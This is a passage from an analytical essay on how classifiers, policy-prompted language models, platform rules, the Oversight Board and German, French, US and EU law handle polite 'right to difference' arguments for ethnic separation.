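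The classifier labelled between 21% and 34% of the posts in these channels as fear speech. Many of the labelled posts accused politicians, scientists or the media, so the category doesn't measure racism. *From Emotion to Expression* (2026), a survey of the field, also distinguishes fear speech from hate speech. Campaigns against smoking and drunk driving try to frighten people too, but they aren't hate speech.

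### Where right-to-difference texts may already be

None of these datasets labels right-to-difference arguments separately, so none can directly test whether a classifier recognises them. Some of the datasets probably contain relevant texts. Yoder and colleagues' English collection drew on Enoch Powell's 1968 "Rivers of Blood" speech and a translation of *The Great Replacement* by the French writer Renaud Camus, but books and manifestos supplied only 17,007 of the original 4.3 million texts. The German far-right Telegram channels probably contain Identitarian posts, but the coding scheme records how a post presents a threat, not what its author believes about culture and descent.

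The closest French resource is a corpus of far-right hate statements that the company Mondeca describes in *Data Mining & AI in Support of Online Hate Speech Detection*. The statements come from essays, the press, political speeches, forums and tweets, and the project considered whether their language was casual, neutral or formal. A corpus like this could be used to test whether a classifier misses more hate in formal writing, which is common in New Right essays. But the project used Twitter's definition of hate speech, so a polite argument for separation would be labelled as hate only if annotators thought that definition covered it.

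## Do language models that apply a written policy do better?

The classifiers described so far learn a definition of racism only through labelled examples. If a platform changes its definition, people have to relabel posts and engineers have to retrain the classifier. A policy-prompted model is a large language model that takes the definition as a written rule, along with a post, and outputs whether the post breaks the rule. A moderator could add criteria for differentialist racism to the rule and apply it to text C the same day.

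A typical decision takes four steps:

1. The platform's software combines the rule, the post and instructions about the form of the answer into one prompt.
2. The model may write out its reasoning, for instance by going through the parts of the rule in turn.
3. It returns a verdict, sometimes with the part of the rule that the post breaks.
4. The software acts on the verdict, as it would on a classifier's score.

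Editing the rule doesn't require retraining the model, so a change takes effect with the next post. But the model still depends on its training to interpret the rule's wording.

### gpt-oss-safeguard

In October 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a model built to apply written policies, in 120b and 20b versions that anyone can download. OpenAI explains in *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) that a developer supplies a policy and a text, and the model returns its reasoning and a conclusion. The approach comes from Safety Reasoner, an internal tool that OpenAI trained by rewarding it when its judgements matched those of human experts. OpenAI recommends the method for nuanced subjects and for harms with too few examples to train a good classifier, and right-to-difference arguments fit both descriptions.

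The table shows scores from OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025). In the first test, each model received several policies at once, and its answer counted as correct only if it was right about all of them. The other columns give F1 scores on a moderation dataset that OpenAI published in 2022 and on ToxicChat, a collection of users' messages to a chatbot.

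| Model | All policies correct | 2022 dataset | ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% | 82.9 | 79.3 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% | 82.9 | 79.9 |
| Safety Reasoner | 52.2% | 82.8 | 81.3 |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 43.2% | 79.8 | 81.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b, before the extra training | 32.5% | 80.4 | 76.7 |
| gpt-oss-20b, before the extra training | 32.1% | 78.7 | 75.9 |

The low figures in the first column partly reflect the strict scoring. A model that was right 86% of the time on each of five unrelated policies would get all five right only 47% of the time. Training the larger model to apply policies raised its score on this test by 14 percentage points, but its F1 on the two public datasets by only about 2.5 points. OpenAI gives no separate result for hate speech, so the scores don't show how the model would classify text C. OpenAI also reports that classifiers trained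 on tens of thousands of well-labelled examples can still do better.

In March 2026, OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) introduced ready-made policies written as prompts for the same model. Other developers have since released models that accept a custom policy. *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (2026) describes a small one, based on a four-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma. The model can give a verdict immediately or first write a short explanation that applies the policy.

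### Two rules applied to three texts

The comparison below is an analysis of how two rules are worded, and no model produced the verdicts. The first rule is a single line: "Remove posts that attack people because of their race, ethnicity, nationality or religion." The second sets out criteria based on those developed earlier for differentialist racism:

"Remove a post if its author supports a demand to separate, exclude or remove people based on their ancestry, and nothing those people or their children could do would exempt them. If the author does not state these criteria openly, infer them from whom the demand covers. Remove the post even if it praises the group."

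| Question | C, cultural difference | D, a minority's request | E, housing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the author want people excluded or removed? | Yes, they "should all go home" | No, the author wants schools | Yes, through fewer admissions |
| Does the demand select them by ancestry? | Yes, since it includes "those who were born here" | Does not arise | No, it applies "wherever they come from" |
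| Could they do anything to be exempt? | No | Does not arise | Does not arise |
| Verdict under the criteria | Remove | Leave | Leave |
| Verdict under the ban on "attacks" | Unclear | Leave | Leave |

C is unclear under the one-line rule because "attack" can mean abusive language or any call to harm people's interests. A model that uses the first meaning will find only compliments and a prediction in C, while one that uses the second will find a demand for mass removal. The rule doesn't define the word, so the result will depend on the model's training.

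The sentence about praise is there because a policy can accidentally protect compliments. *Policy Over Purpose* (2026), an audit of how moderation models treat reclaimed slurs, describes the hate-speech policy supplied with ShieldGemma, a model for checking texts against such policies. The policy forbids promoting discrimination but permits positive references to a protected group. Text C arguably does both, so a model would have to apply one clause over the other.

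The longer rule also has drawbacks. Like the criteria it is based on, it doesn't account for how much power a group has, so a model applying it would remove a post defending the Santa Clara Pueblo's membership rule. A platform could tell the model to send a reviewer doubtful cases, such as a version of C without "including those who were born here".

Writing clear criteria is also hard. *AI-Assisted Systematization for Evaluating GenAI Systems* (Agarwal, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) compared three detailed specifications of "hate-based rhetoric". A language model wrote one from a single prompt, a group of model-based agents wrote another after a literature search and a simulated expert discussion, and the researchers adapted the third from a published definition and its coding manual. Each broke the concept into patterns, such as a text that mentions a target group and expresses hate towards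 it, and listed the possible groups and expressions. An expert on hateful content gave all three the lowest score for clarity, 1 out of 5. This is one person's judgement, but it suggests that a long list of categories can still leave its terms vague.

Even an imperfect policy may work better than a definition alone. In *Open-Domain Safety Policy Construction* (2026), Wu, Liu and colleagues built a system that searches the web and drafts a full policy from a short description of a subject. On OpenAI's 2022 dataset, two small language models classified texts better with these policies than with only a definition. In several of the five subjects tested, the drafts worked about as well as expert-written policies.

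### Detailed rules on Bluesky

Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, tested how adding detail to a policy affects moderation on a real platform. They labelled 4,000 posts from the social network Bluesky by hand. They gave models Bluesky's short descriptions of each kind of violation, then added its general principles, detailed enforcement rules, or both. The complete policy was about 3,000 words long.

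With only the short descriptions, the models flagged far more posts than the human annotators did. The detailed rules roughly halved the share they flagged and raised F1 by up to 25%. On 1,000 random posts, of which the annotators judged 2.7% unsafe, Gemini 3.5 with the complete policy had a precision of 0.55 and a recall of 0.67, while GPT-5.6 had 0.31 and 0.58. Every post that Bluesky's own moderation system had flagged was unsafe, but it caught only 12% of the unsafe posts. These figures are rough because the sample contained so few unsafe posts.

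The improvement may not carry over to hate speech. Bluesky doesn't publish the rules its human moderators use for the labels "intolerance", "threat" and "rude", so Majumdar and colleagues took the detailed rules from the company that automates Bluesky's other labels, which cover nudity, graphic images and self-harm. Rules about which body parts a picture may show are easier to specify than rules about when a demand for separation is racist.

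Training a model to apply written policies did not guarantee that it would flag fewer posts either. Shieldstral, a 2026 model trained to apply whatever policy it is given, flagged 34% of the random posts under Bluesky's policy, while the general-purpose model it was compared with flagged 10%.

Processing all 4,000 posts cost between $17 and $63 with GPT-5.6 and between $26 and $49 with Gemini 3.5, depending on how much of the policy the prompt included. Many posts contained images, which add to the cost. At those prices, a platform checking ten million similar posts a day would pay roughly $42,000 to $158,000 daily. Gemma 4, which a platform can run on its own machines, processed about 49 posts a minute with the complete policy, so the same platform would need about 140 copies running continuously.

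OpenAI has a similar problem with Safety Reasoner, and safety reasoning has used as much as 16% of total computing power in some of its recent launches. For some subjects, it first uses small, fast classifiers to choose which texts Safety Reasoner examines. If a platform did this for hate speech and its first classifier reacted mainly to abusive words, text C would get a low score and never reach the model that could apply the detailed rule. To avoid this, the first classifier would have to select posts by subject, for example everything about immigration.

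Another way to save money is to skip the written reasoning. Mazzoni and Failla (2026), in *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation*, tested two models, Jev and Laya, that accept written rules and past decisions but return only a choice or a probability. One of their datasets covers 41 categories from Facebook's hate-speech policy. Showing Jev similar posts that moderators had already decided generally helped it choose the right rule. Past decisions often changed how many posts Laya flagged without making it better at telling harmful posts from harmless ones. A platform could therefore attach a few decided cases like C to its policy, but it would have to check that they made the model more accurate, not just stricter.

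### What definitions and examples added in tests on antisemitism

Antisemitism is a useful comparison because people often express it without slurs, and Balibar considers its modern form the prototype of racism based on difference. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Detecting Antisemitism* (Patel, Mehta and Blackburn, 2025) tested eight openly available models on 11,315 English tweets about Jews, Israel and antisemitism. Human annotators had marked 17% of the tweets as antisemitic using the International Holocaust Remembrance Alliance (IHRA) definition, so the researchers could give the models the same definition.

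They started with a prompt that contained no definition, then made it more elaborate:

- *A short definition* made little difference to most models and slightly reduced the scores of some.
- *The definition with IHRA's examples* improved most models further, but two got worse.
- *A request to think step by step*, added to the definition and examples, had mixed effects.
- *Guided reasoning* helped every model. This prompt told the model to break the post down, look for sarcasm, coded language and quotation, decide whether the author was promoting antisemitism or raising awareness of it, compare the post with the definition, and judge the author's attitude to Jewish people.

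The best model, Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters, reached an F1 of 0.66 when the researchers ran the guided-reasoning prompt 30 times and took the majority answer. That was 0.09 higher than with the definition and examples alone. On an earlier version of the dataset, Llama scored 0.73, while a GPT-3.5 model that another team had trained on about 22,000 labelled examples scored 0.70. A carefully written prompt can therefore compete with a trained classifier, though GPT-3.5 is now an old model.

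Patel and colleagues also removed the five reasoning steps one at a time. The steps about sarcasm, the author's purpose and the author's attitude contributed most. For most models, removing the instruction to compare the post with the definition may have improved the results. The models could apparently do much of the task by working out what the author felt about Jewish people. That approach could fail on C, whose author expresses admiration for the group.

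Halevy, Mendelsohn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Models for Antisemitic Incident Classification*, asked GPT-4o and a small version of Llama to sort 4,410 reports of antisemitic incidents from American campuses into nine types. These were short reports of incidents such as an assault or a swastika on a fence, not the hateful posts themselves. Adding definitions of each type to the prompt raised GPT-4o's F1 from 56% to 67% on incidents involving speech or symbols, and from 62% to 75% on traditional antisemitic stereotypes and conspiracy theories. Examples helped more with physical acts, raising F1 from 56% to 66%.

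These results give some reason to expect that a definition would help with C, which also belongs to a recognisable tradition of argument. But the reports describe incidents from the outside, often in a sentence that identifies what was hostile about them, while a model reading C has to detect the hostility without such a description.

Small changes to a prompt can have large effects. The small Llama model's F1 for sorting the campus incidents into two broad categories ranged from 15% to 73%, depending on the prompt. It did best when it was told to assume that every incident was antisemitic, which left it one fewer decision to make. GPT-4o varied much less, from 36% to 41%. On a second set of incidents, however, adding definitions reduced the share that GPT-4o identified as antisemitic from 98% to 91%. A platform therefore can't assume that a longer rule will work better, even with a stronger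 model.

Definitions also made the small model more likely to flag harmless mentions of Jewish people. Halevy and colleagues had GPT-4o write thousands of news items about ordinary events such as Passover meals and folk dance classes. The small Llama model flagged 1.6% of these items as antisemitic without definitions and 13.4% with definitions. GPT-4o flagged none, but did worse on 224 real articles from student newspapers, chosen because they contained words related to Jews, Israel or Palestine. Judging from its scores, it flagged 10 of the 19 articles that described an antisemitic incident and 27 that did not.

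In the 2025 study, researchers examined 260 tweets that all eight models had misjudged in the same way. The largest group, 28%, involved offensive language or stereotypes. This group included most of the false alarms, such as a baseball player's nickname that the models flagged because it resembles a slur. Quotations and news reports made up another 25%, including most of the antisemitic tweets that all the models missed.

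### Political slant

A political slant can come from the rule or from the model. Critics object that some of IHRA's examples restrict legitimate criticism of Israel, and Halevy and colleagues left out incidents whose only labels concerned opposition to Israel. A model that applied IHRA's examples perfectly would still reproduce whatever bias they contain. The models also went beyond the rule when all eight flagged a tweet saying that weapons made in Israel were used for genocide, although the annotators, following the same definition, had judged it not antisemitic.

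These studies don't show whether the models favour the political left or right. Gemma 4 often labelled Bluesky posts rude when another model, Qwen 3.5, labelled them safe, but Majumdar and colleagues did not examine whether such differences systematically disadvantage particular authors or targets. A slant could affect the moderation of right-to-difference arguments in either direction. One model might classify any proposal to reduce immigration as racist and remove text E, while another might classify the separatist conclusion as an ordinary position on immigration and leave text C up.

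### Giving several models different roles

*Improving Implicit Hate Speech Detection via a Community-Driven Multi-Agent Framework* (Gajewska, Budzynska and Chudziak, 2026) describes an attempt to supply missing context by giving copies of a language model different roles. One copy, the "moderator", first judges a post. If its judgment is uncertain, the system retrieves Wikipedia articles about the group the post mentions, and a second copy uses them to comment as a representative of that group. The moderator then decides. For example, if a post called for a return to how things once were in the American South, the articles would explain slavery and segregation.

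The team tested the system on 600 statements from *ToxiGen*, 100 about each of six groups, using Gemini 2.5 Flash for every role.

| Method | Hateful statements found | Harmless statements left alone |
|---|---|---|
| Plain instruction | 42.2% | 97.7% |
| Instruction with examples | 51.3% | 96.5% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 59.3% | 95.5% |
| Moderator with community advice | 75.0% | 96.9% |

Without the advice, the moderator found only about 35% of the hateful statements and none of those about LGBTQ people. That was worse than the result with the plain instruction, probably because the moderator's prompt led it to leave doubtful cases for consultation. The 16-point gain over step-by-step reasoning is therefore a better measure of the advice's benefit. Even that comparison doesn't show whether the articles or the second opinion helped, because no model working alone received the same articles.

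The moderator would request advice on text C only if it detected a possible problem, and the polite wording could prevent that. The articles might also cover the wrong subject. C is hard to judge because of the history of its argument, so an article on ethnopluralism would help more than one on the group's history.

In *SPAR-Hate*, Lyu, Lin and colleagues (2026) give a model three roles for every post. A "victim" considers the harm felt by the targeted group, a "moderator" looks for broken rules, and a "cultural bystander" interprets slang and local references. An "auditor" then compares their answers. The system has to name each target, quote the words about it and say whether they are harmful. The strictest score gives credit only if all three are exactly right.

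On 800 English posts, the roles raised the strict score of Qwen3, a 14-billion-parameter model, from 11.1 to 18.7 out of 100. Three calls with the same general prompt, combined in the same way, scored only 11.6, so the gain didn't come just from asking more often. On Chinese posts, the strict score rose from 7.7 to 8.7. The Chinese version of the cultural bystander role had a dictionary of 829 slang terms, but removing the role barely changed the average across all measures.

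Requiring a quotation could help with C, because a reviewer would immediately see the words "should all go home, including those who were born here". But it makes classification slower. The English run took more than eight hours on two graphics cards, or about 37 seconds per post.

### Does the model follow the rule, and does its explanation show why?

A model may make the same decisions about hate speech whatever policy it is given. *Alignment Inertia* (Barreto, Roesti and Tahaei, 2026) tested this by asking two small models to remove or allow 500 tweets from the data of Davidson and colleagues, first with no policy, then with a permissive policy that banned only explicit dehumanisation and a restrictive one that banned all slurs and offensive language. Under the permissive policy, Llama 3.1 allowed 51% of the tweets it had originally removed, and Mistral allowed 73%. Under the restrictive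 policy, Llama removed 48% of the tweets it had originally allowed, and Mistral removed 58%.

The study treats every unchanged verdict as resistance to the new policy, but many verdicts should have stayed the same. Llama had originally allowed 127 tweets. The published percentages imply that annotators had labelled 99 of these neither hateful nor offensive, so the restrictive policy gave no obvious reason to remove them. Only the other 28 needed a new verdict, but Llama changed about 61. At least 33 of those changes were probably mistakes, so Llama's accuracy did not improve when it became stricter.

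The researchers also trained Llama on 1,500 tweets labelled according to the restrictive policy. The share of changed verdicts fell to 21%, which they count as a failure. But the same percentages imply that the trained model changed 22 of the 28 verdicts that needed changing and only 5 of the other 99. If so, training on examples worked much better than the written rule, consistent with OpenAI's remark about trained classifiers. Larger models may follow written rules more closely than these two.

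A model's written explanation may not show whether it used the rule. OpenAI warns that gpt-oss-safeguard's reasoning can contain invented content, including language that doesn't reflect the policy it received. Majumdar and colleagues asked models to quote the parts of Bluesky's policy that supported their verdicts. Gemma 4 never cited half of the 177 rules. When it and Qwen 3.5 reached different verdicts, they also tended to cite different rules, and two of the researchers often disagreed about which model had decided better (kappa 0.27). Even when a quotation plausibly supports the verdict, the model might have reached it for another reason, such as the mention of a minority.

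A moderator can test a model's explanation by changing the post. Suppose a model removes C with the explanation that the demand covers people born in the country. The moderator could replace "including those who were born here" with "if a court has ordered them to leave" and run the model again. If it still removes the post and gives much the same explanation, the original phrase probably didn't decide the verdict.

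## Do platform rules and laws prohibit the "right to difference" argument?

A post like text C can stay online because the classifier misses a violation of the platform's rules or because the rules allow the post. A better classifier solves only the first problem. If the rules allow C, a classifier that leaves it up is working correctly, and the platform would have to change its rules for the post to be removed.

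A Facebook comment saying that Romani people "should not exist" illustrates the first problem. Meta, which owns Facebook, initially left the comment up. After the Oversight Board, a panel that Meta created to review its decisions, raised the case in 2025, Meta agreed that the comment broke its ban on calls for exclusion and removed it. Meta had a suitable rule but had failed to apply it. Whether the large platforms have a suitable rule for C depends on how they define exclusion, which ideologies they ban by name and how freely they allow debate about immigration.

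### Calls for exclusion

Meta's *Hateful Conduct* policy, as of late November 2026, bans calls for excluding or segregating people because of their race, ethnicity, national origin, religion or another protected characteristic. The ban covers denying people political rights, jobs or social services, and also "general exclusion", for which Meta's example is "No X allowed!" C seems to call for general exclusion because it demands that an entire group leave the country, and Meta makes no exception for demands that come with praise.

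Two other parts of the policy make the result less certain. Meta notes that people sometimes call for exclusion when discussing political subjects such as immigration, and says its rules leave room for this, but doesn't explain how much. It also protects immigrants and refugees, as such, only from the most severe attacks, such as comparisons with animals or accusations of violent crime, and calls for exclusion belong to the less severe tier. If C's author replaced the group's name with "immigrants", the ban might no longer apply. A moderator could object that people "born here" are not immigrants, so the word must stand for an ethnic group. Meta sometimes treats a word as a proxy for a protected characteristic, "based on local nuance".

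The policy was clearer before Meta rewrote it in January 2025. Meta's own comparison of the two versions shows several changes that affect right-to-difference arguments:

- The old version defined explicit exclusion as "things like expelling certain groups or saying they are not allowed". The new one refers to "general exclusion" and no longer mentions expulsion.
- The old version also covered "aspirational or conditional statements", which could include a wish that a group would leave. The new one covers calls, support and statements of intent.
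- Meta added immigration to the subjects on which its rules leave room for calls for exclusion. It also dropped a requirement that people who use the room for such speech make their intention clear.
- Meta deleted a ban on saying that a protected group "shouldn't exist".

The comment about Romani people would have matched the deleted ban almost word for word. Meta still removed the comment in 2025 as a call for exclusion, so the new version can cover more than its single example suggests. But the comment was openly contemptuous and did not propose an immigration policy, so its removal doesn't show what Meta would do with C.

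YouTube's rule on segregation leaves a larger gap. Google's *Hate speech policy* for YouTube bans content that claims a group is superior in order to justify violence, discrimination, segregation or exclusion. Ethnopluralists do not claim that any group is superior, so C would not break this rule even though it demands separation. YouTube also bans, more generally, promoting hatred against people because of attributes such as ethnicity, nationality and immigration status. A reviewer could apply that ban to C, but would first have to decide that a text full of admiration promotes hatred.

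TikTok's rules fit C better. According to its *California AB 587 Social Media Companies Terms of Service Report* (2026), the guidelines that took effect in September 2025 ban "encouraging violence, segregation, discrimination, or other harm" towards people because of protected attributes, which include immigration status. The guidelines define hateful ideologies as belief systems that "exclude, oppress, or otherwise discriminate" based on such attributes, so an ideology can meet the definition without ranking anyone. Users may discuss public policies that affect protected groups if they make no hateful attacks.

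TikTok may also leave a post up but keep it out of the For You feed, its main stream of recommended videos, if the post "indirectly demeans or furthers exclusion of protected groups". A moderator who found C too ambiguous to remove could therefore still limit its audience. The previous guidelines, which TikTok (2024) released that April, banned "explicit or implicit" attacks on a protected group. The 2025 version drops those words, though several of its bans can still apply to implicit statements. According to Too Long Didn't Read's *Community Guidelines* (2026), TikTok announced in August 2026 that another version would replace the 2025 version on 24 September.

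X has the shortest general rule of the four: users may not "attack other people" on the basis of race, ethnicity, national origin and other listed characteristics. Immigration status is not on the list. Whether C breaks this rule depends on what counts as an attack, as with the earlier one-line rule. X's *California Terms of Service Report* for the end of 2023 stated that the company's terms of service did not define "hate speech" or "racism", although it had separate policies on hateful conduct and abuse. The report for late 2024 also describes how X uses common text patterns and keywords to react quickly to new violations. X may send the posts it finds this way to human reviewers before acting, but C contains no obvious keyword.

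The table compares Meta's rules from November 2026, YouTube's and X's rules from July 2026, and TikTok's 2025 guidelines. The last column is a judgment about the wording, not a platform's decision.

| Platform | Exclusion or segregation | Immigration | Text C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Bans calls for either because of a protected characteristic | Protects immigrants only from the most severe attacks; leaves room for political debate | Probably prohibited |
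| YouTube | Bans claims of superiority that justify either | Protects immigration status | Unclear; outside the specific ban |
| TikTok | Bans encouraging segregation or discrimination | Protects immigration status; allows discussion of policy | Probably prohibited |
| X | Bans "attacks" | Does not list immigration status | Unclear |

Text D (the request for minority-language schools) and text E (the complaint about housing) break none of these rules. Meta and TikTok also explicitly allow criticism of hateful views, which should protect text F.

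### Banning an ideology by name

A platform can also ban support for a doctrine. Before 2019, Facebook already banned white supremacism, but not white nationalism or white separatism. In *Standing Against Hate* (2019), Facebook explained that it had been thinking of nationalism and separatism in general, including "American pride and Basque separatism", which matter to many people's identity. After three months of talks with civil society groups and academics, it concluded that it could not meaningfully separate white nationalism and white separatism from white supremacism and organised hate groups. It then banned praise and support for white nationalism and white separatism, but still allowed people to show pride in their ethnic heritage.

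Facebook originally held back because a broad ban on separatism would affect minorities who want self-government, which is a version of the problem posed by text D. The company avoided this by adding the word "white". That word also makes the ban less useful against ethnopluralists, who often call for every people to have its own territory and don't mention white people. Meta's *Dangerous Organizations and Individuals* policy still lists four hateful ideologies: Nazism, white supremacy, white nationalism and white separatism. It doesn't mention Identitarianism or ethnopluralism. A moderator could classify text C as white separatism only by inferring that its "we" means white people.

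The same policy allows Meta to ban an organisation for repeated hateful conduct, on or off its platforms. Such a ban could apply to an ethnopluralist group even if its individual posts were ambiguous. But Meta keeps its list of banned organisations secret, so outsiders can't check which ethnopluralist groups are on it. Meta's *Our Approach To Dangerous Organizations and Individuals* gives security and legal risks as the reasons for the secrecy.

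TikTok went further in October 2020, announcing action against white nationalism, the theory of "white genocide", and coded language that could make hatred seem normal, according to GigaLaw's *TikTok Broadens Effort Against White Nationalism Content* (2020). The announcement, preserved in UQAM's *Countering hate on TikTok*, names "movements such as Identitarianism" among those TikTok would remove. The 2025 guidelines do not name Identitarianism, though they do name the "Great Replacement Theory", the claim that elites are deliberately replacing Europeans with immigrants. TikTok may still remove Identitarian posts under its general definition of hateful ideologies.

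Naming an ideology in platform rules also doesn't ensure that moderators find its supporters. Ten months after TikTok's announcement, the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which studies extremism, published *HateScape* (2021). The report's sample of 1,030 TikTok videos included some that promoted white supremacist conspiracy theories. This was a failure to enforce existing rules. The researchers searched for hateful videos, so the sample can't show how common they were on TikTok.

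Even when a platform's rules name an ideology, a moderator has to decide whether a post supports it. In April 2025 the Oversight Board considered two Facebook posts that showed South Africa's apartheid-era flag. Apartheid was a system of white separatism, but a majority of the Board upheld Meta's decision to leave the posts up because they did not clearly advocate exclusion or segregation. The Board also found conflicting language in Meta's rules on hateful ideologies, and Meta promised to clarify them.

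### How the Oversight Board reads implied hatred

On 23 April 2025, the Board published decisions on two posts about immigration that Meta had left up. One, from the Polish far-right party Confederation, showed a Black man behind Prime Minister Donald Tusk. Its caption linked the man to the European Union's migration pact and called him a *murzyn*, an old Polish word for a Black person that many Poles consider insulting. The Board ruled that Meta should add the word to its list of slurs, since people now use it to demean Black people. In the other post, a German page wrote that the country needed no more "gang rape specialists" and blamed the Green Party's immigration policy. The Board read this as an accusation against migrants as a group, which Meta's rules prohibit even though they allow criticism of immigration policy.

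A third decision that day concerned posts from the anti-Muslim and anti-immigrant riots in Britain in the summer of 2024. One post was an AI-generated picture of Muslim men, one holding a knife, chasing a crying toddler outside Parliament. The picture contained no general statement about Muslims, but the Board held that it portrayed them as violent and that Meta should remove it. The Board also criticised Meta for announcing its January 2025 rule changes hastily and without explaining whether it had first examined their effects on human rights.

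In September 2026, Meta and the Board again disagreed about implied meaning. The Oversight Board's *AI Video Faking UK Politician's Immigration Views* examines a video from November 2025 that appeared to show a Labour councillor in Scotland giving a speech she had never made. In the video, she welcomes refugees "even if they rape our women", on the grounds that white people do that too. Two people, including the councillor, reported it, but Meta's systems did not prioritize it for human review. Both appealed, and again no person at Meta looked at it.

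When the Board raised the case, Meta decided that the video broke none of its rules, because the video accused only some refugees of rape. A majority of the Board disagreed, arguing that the video accused refugees as an entire group of serious crime and predatory sexual behaviour, and that Meta had to remove it as hateful conduct. A minority argued that the video targeted the politician's supposed opinion, not all or most refugees, and that Meta should require stronger grounds for removing political speech. The Board's ruling was binding. Meta had 60 days to respond to the accompanying recommendations, according to *Oversight Board says Meta's deepfake rules are fundamentally inadequate* (Constantin, 2026).

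The two sides disagreed about how many refugees the sentence covered, and neither relied on insulting words. The wording supports both readings, and a company that gives a speaker the benefit of the doubt will usually adopt the narrower one. The majority looked instead at what viewers would take from a video that presents welcoming refugees as accepting rape.

The majority's method would not help much with C. In the video, the Board had to infer how large a group the accusation covered, and accusing a group of violent crime breaks one of Meta's strictest rules. C clearly covers the whole group but accuses nobody. Readers have to infer its premise that people inherit their culture, which Meta has no rule against. If the ban on exclusion applies to C, it is because of C's demand. The video would also have been harder to prohibit if the fake councillor had only wanted refugees to "go home",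 since Meta doesn't protect refugees as such from calls for exclusion.

### What courts infer from a body of statements

Courts deciding whether to ban an organisation can examine years of speeches, programmes and leaders' remarks rather than a single sentence. In January 2017, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court considered whether to ban the far-right National Democratic Party (NPD). One party publication had said that an African or Asian could never become German, because a passport doesn't change a person's biological inheritance. This claim closely resembles text B.

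The court compared such statements with the party's programme and concluded that the NPD wanted a state based on ethnic descent, in which citizens of other origins would not have equal rights. Under Germany's constitution, all citizens are part of the people, whatever their ancestry. The court held that the party's ethnic concept of the people violated human dignity. But it did not ban the party, because there was too little evidence that such a small party could achieve its aims. In 2024 the court excluded the party, by then renamed Die Heimat ("The Homeland"), from state funding for six years.

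A single call for people to leave may be lawful in Germany. In 2010 the Constitutional Court overturned incitement convictions over posters in Augsburg that advertised a campaign for the "return of foreigners". It found that the lower courts had not adequately shown that the posters denied foreigners their human dignity. German courts generally may not punish an ambiguous statement until they have ruled out plausible lawful readings. Text C has fewer such readings than the posters because it includes people born in the country, but a prosecutor would still have to prove incitement to hatred or an attack on human dignity.

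The Federal Administrative Court applied a similar distinction to a whole organisation when it ruled on *Compact*, a far-right magazine. The interior ministry had banned the magazine's publisher in July 2024, and the court lifted the ban in June 2025. The court did find unconstitutional ideas in the magazine, citing its promotion of Martin Sellner's remigration concept. In the court's view, this concept treats citizens of migrant descent as second-class citizens and so violates their human dignity. But the court held that these ideas did not yet define the organisation, and that many of the other statements against migration could be understood as exaggerated criticism of government policy, which freedom of expression protects.

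In May 2024, in a separate series of cases about the AfD, the higher administrative court in Münster upheld the domestic intelligence agency's classification of the party as a suspected extremist organisation. The classification determines how closely the agency may watch the party but does not ban it. The judges distinguished between describing a people by its ethnicity and culture, which is not in itself unconstitutional, and using that description to question the legal equality of citizens. Based on a large number of statements, they found grounds to suspect that a significant part of the party wanted to give citizens of migrant descent a lower legal status.

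In May 2025 the agency raised the AfD's classification to confirmed extremist, then suspended the decision while the party challenged it. In February 2026 the administrative court in Cologne provisionally barred the agency from using the higher classification. The court found strong grounds for suspecting unconstitutional aims within the party, but not enough to conclude that these aims characterised the party as a whole. The ruling did not affect the party's earlier classification as a suspected case.

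German judges therefore treat the distinction between foreigners and citizens as decisive. They look for a demand, based on descent, that would take away existing rights. This describes C but not a demand to stop admitting people of a certain descent, even though that can also be differentialist racism.

France dissolved Génération identitaire, the country's best-known Identitarian group, by decree on 3 March 2021. French law lets the government dissolve organisations that provoke discrimination, hatred or violence because of people's origin or religion, that spread ideas tending to justify them, or that resemble private militias. The government relied on the group's slogans, its leaders' statements and its patrols against migrants at the border. In May 2021 a judge of the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, refused to suspend the dissolution. The decree did not make ethnopluralism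 a crime, so a former member could still publish an essay defending it. A prosecutor would need to show that the essay itself broke the law, for instance by inciting hatred.

These courts had evidence that platforms usually ignore when they review a single post. If an account had spent years demanding the removal of citizens because of their ancestry, a moderator would have good reason to read its ambiguous "Remigration now!" as the same demand. But the Compact and AfD cases show that even a large collection of statements can leave judges unconvinced. The more varied an organisation's output, the harder it is to attribute one doctrine to the whole.

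### American protection and European procedure

In the United States, the First Amendment would almost certainly protect C. The leading case, *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), involved a Ku Klux Klan leader who had said on film that Black people, for whom he used a slur, should be returned to Africa and Jews to Israel. The Supreme Court overturned his conviction, holding that the government may not punish people for advocating force or lawbreaking unless they intend to incite imminent lawless action and are likely to succeed. C makes a politer version of the Klan leader's demand and does not advocate violence.

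The First Amendment restricts the government, not private companies, so Meta and TikTok can remove C in the United States under their own rules. The amendment also limits what a state can require companies to disclose about those rules. California had required platforms to report whether they defined categories such as hate speech and racism. TikTok left these disclosures out of its report covering late 2025, citing a 2024 federal appeals court decision in a lawsuit brought by X.

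The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) does not define hate speech either. What counts as illegal content depends on other EU laws and on those of each member state. A 2008 EU decision requires members to criminalise public incitement to violence or hatred against groups defined by race, colour, religion, descent, or national or ethnic origin. Each country applies this in its own way, so C might be lawful in one member state and illegal in another. The DSA mainly regulates how platforms make decisions:

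- *Notices*: users must be able to report illegal content, and the platform has to process the reports diligently.
- *Terms*: platforms have to explain their rules clearly and apply them with regard to users' fundamental rights, including freedom of expression.
- *Reasons and appeals*: the platform must tell an author why it removed or demoted a post, and must offer a way to complain.
- *Risk assessment*: platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess and reduce systemic risks, including the spread of illegal content and harm to fundamental rights.

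The DSA doesn't require platforms to search all posts for illegal content or to remove lawful racism. A reader who believes that C breaks German law can report it to Facebook as illegal even if Meta's own rules allow it. Most disputes don't reach the question of legality, because platforms generally rely on their own rules. For example, a record in the European Commission's *Statement of reason details* covers a text posted in May 2026 that a platform judged to be harassment. The platform cited its community guidelines, answered "N/A" when asked whether the content was illegal, and applied its decision in 29 European countries. A platform could likewise act on C throughout Europe without considering whether the post was illegal in any one country.

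### The case against prohibition

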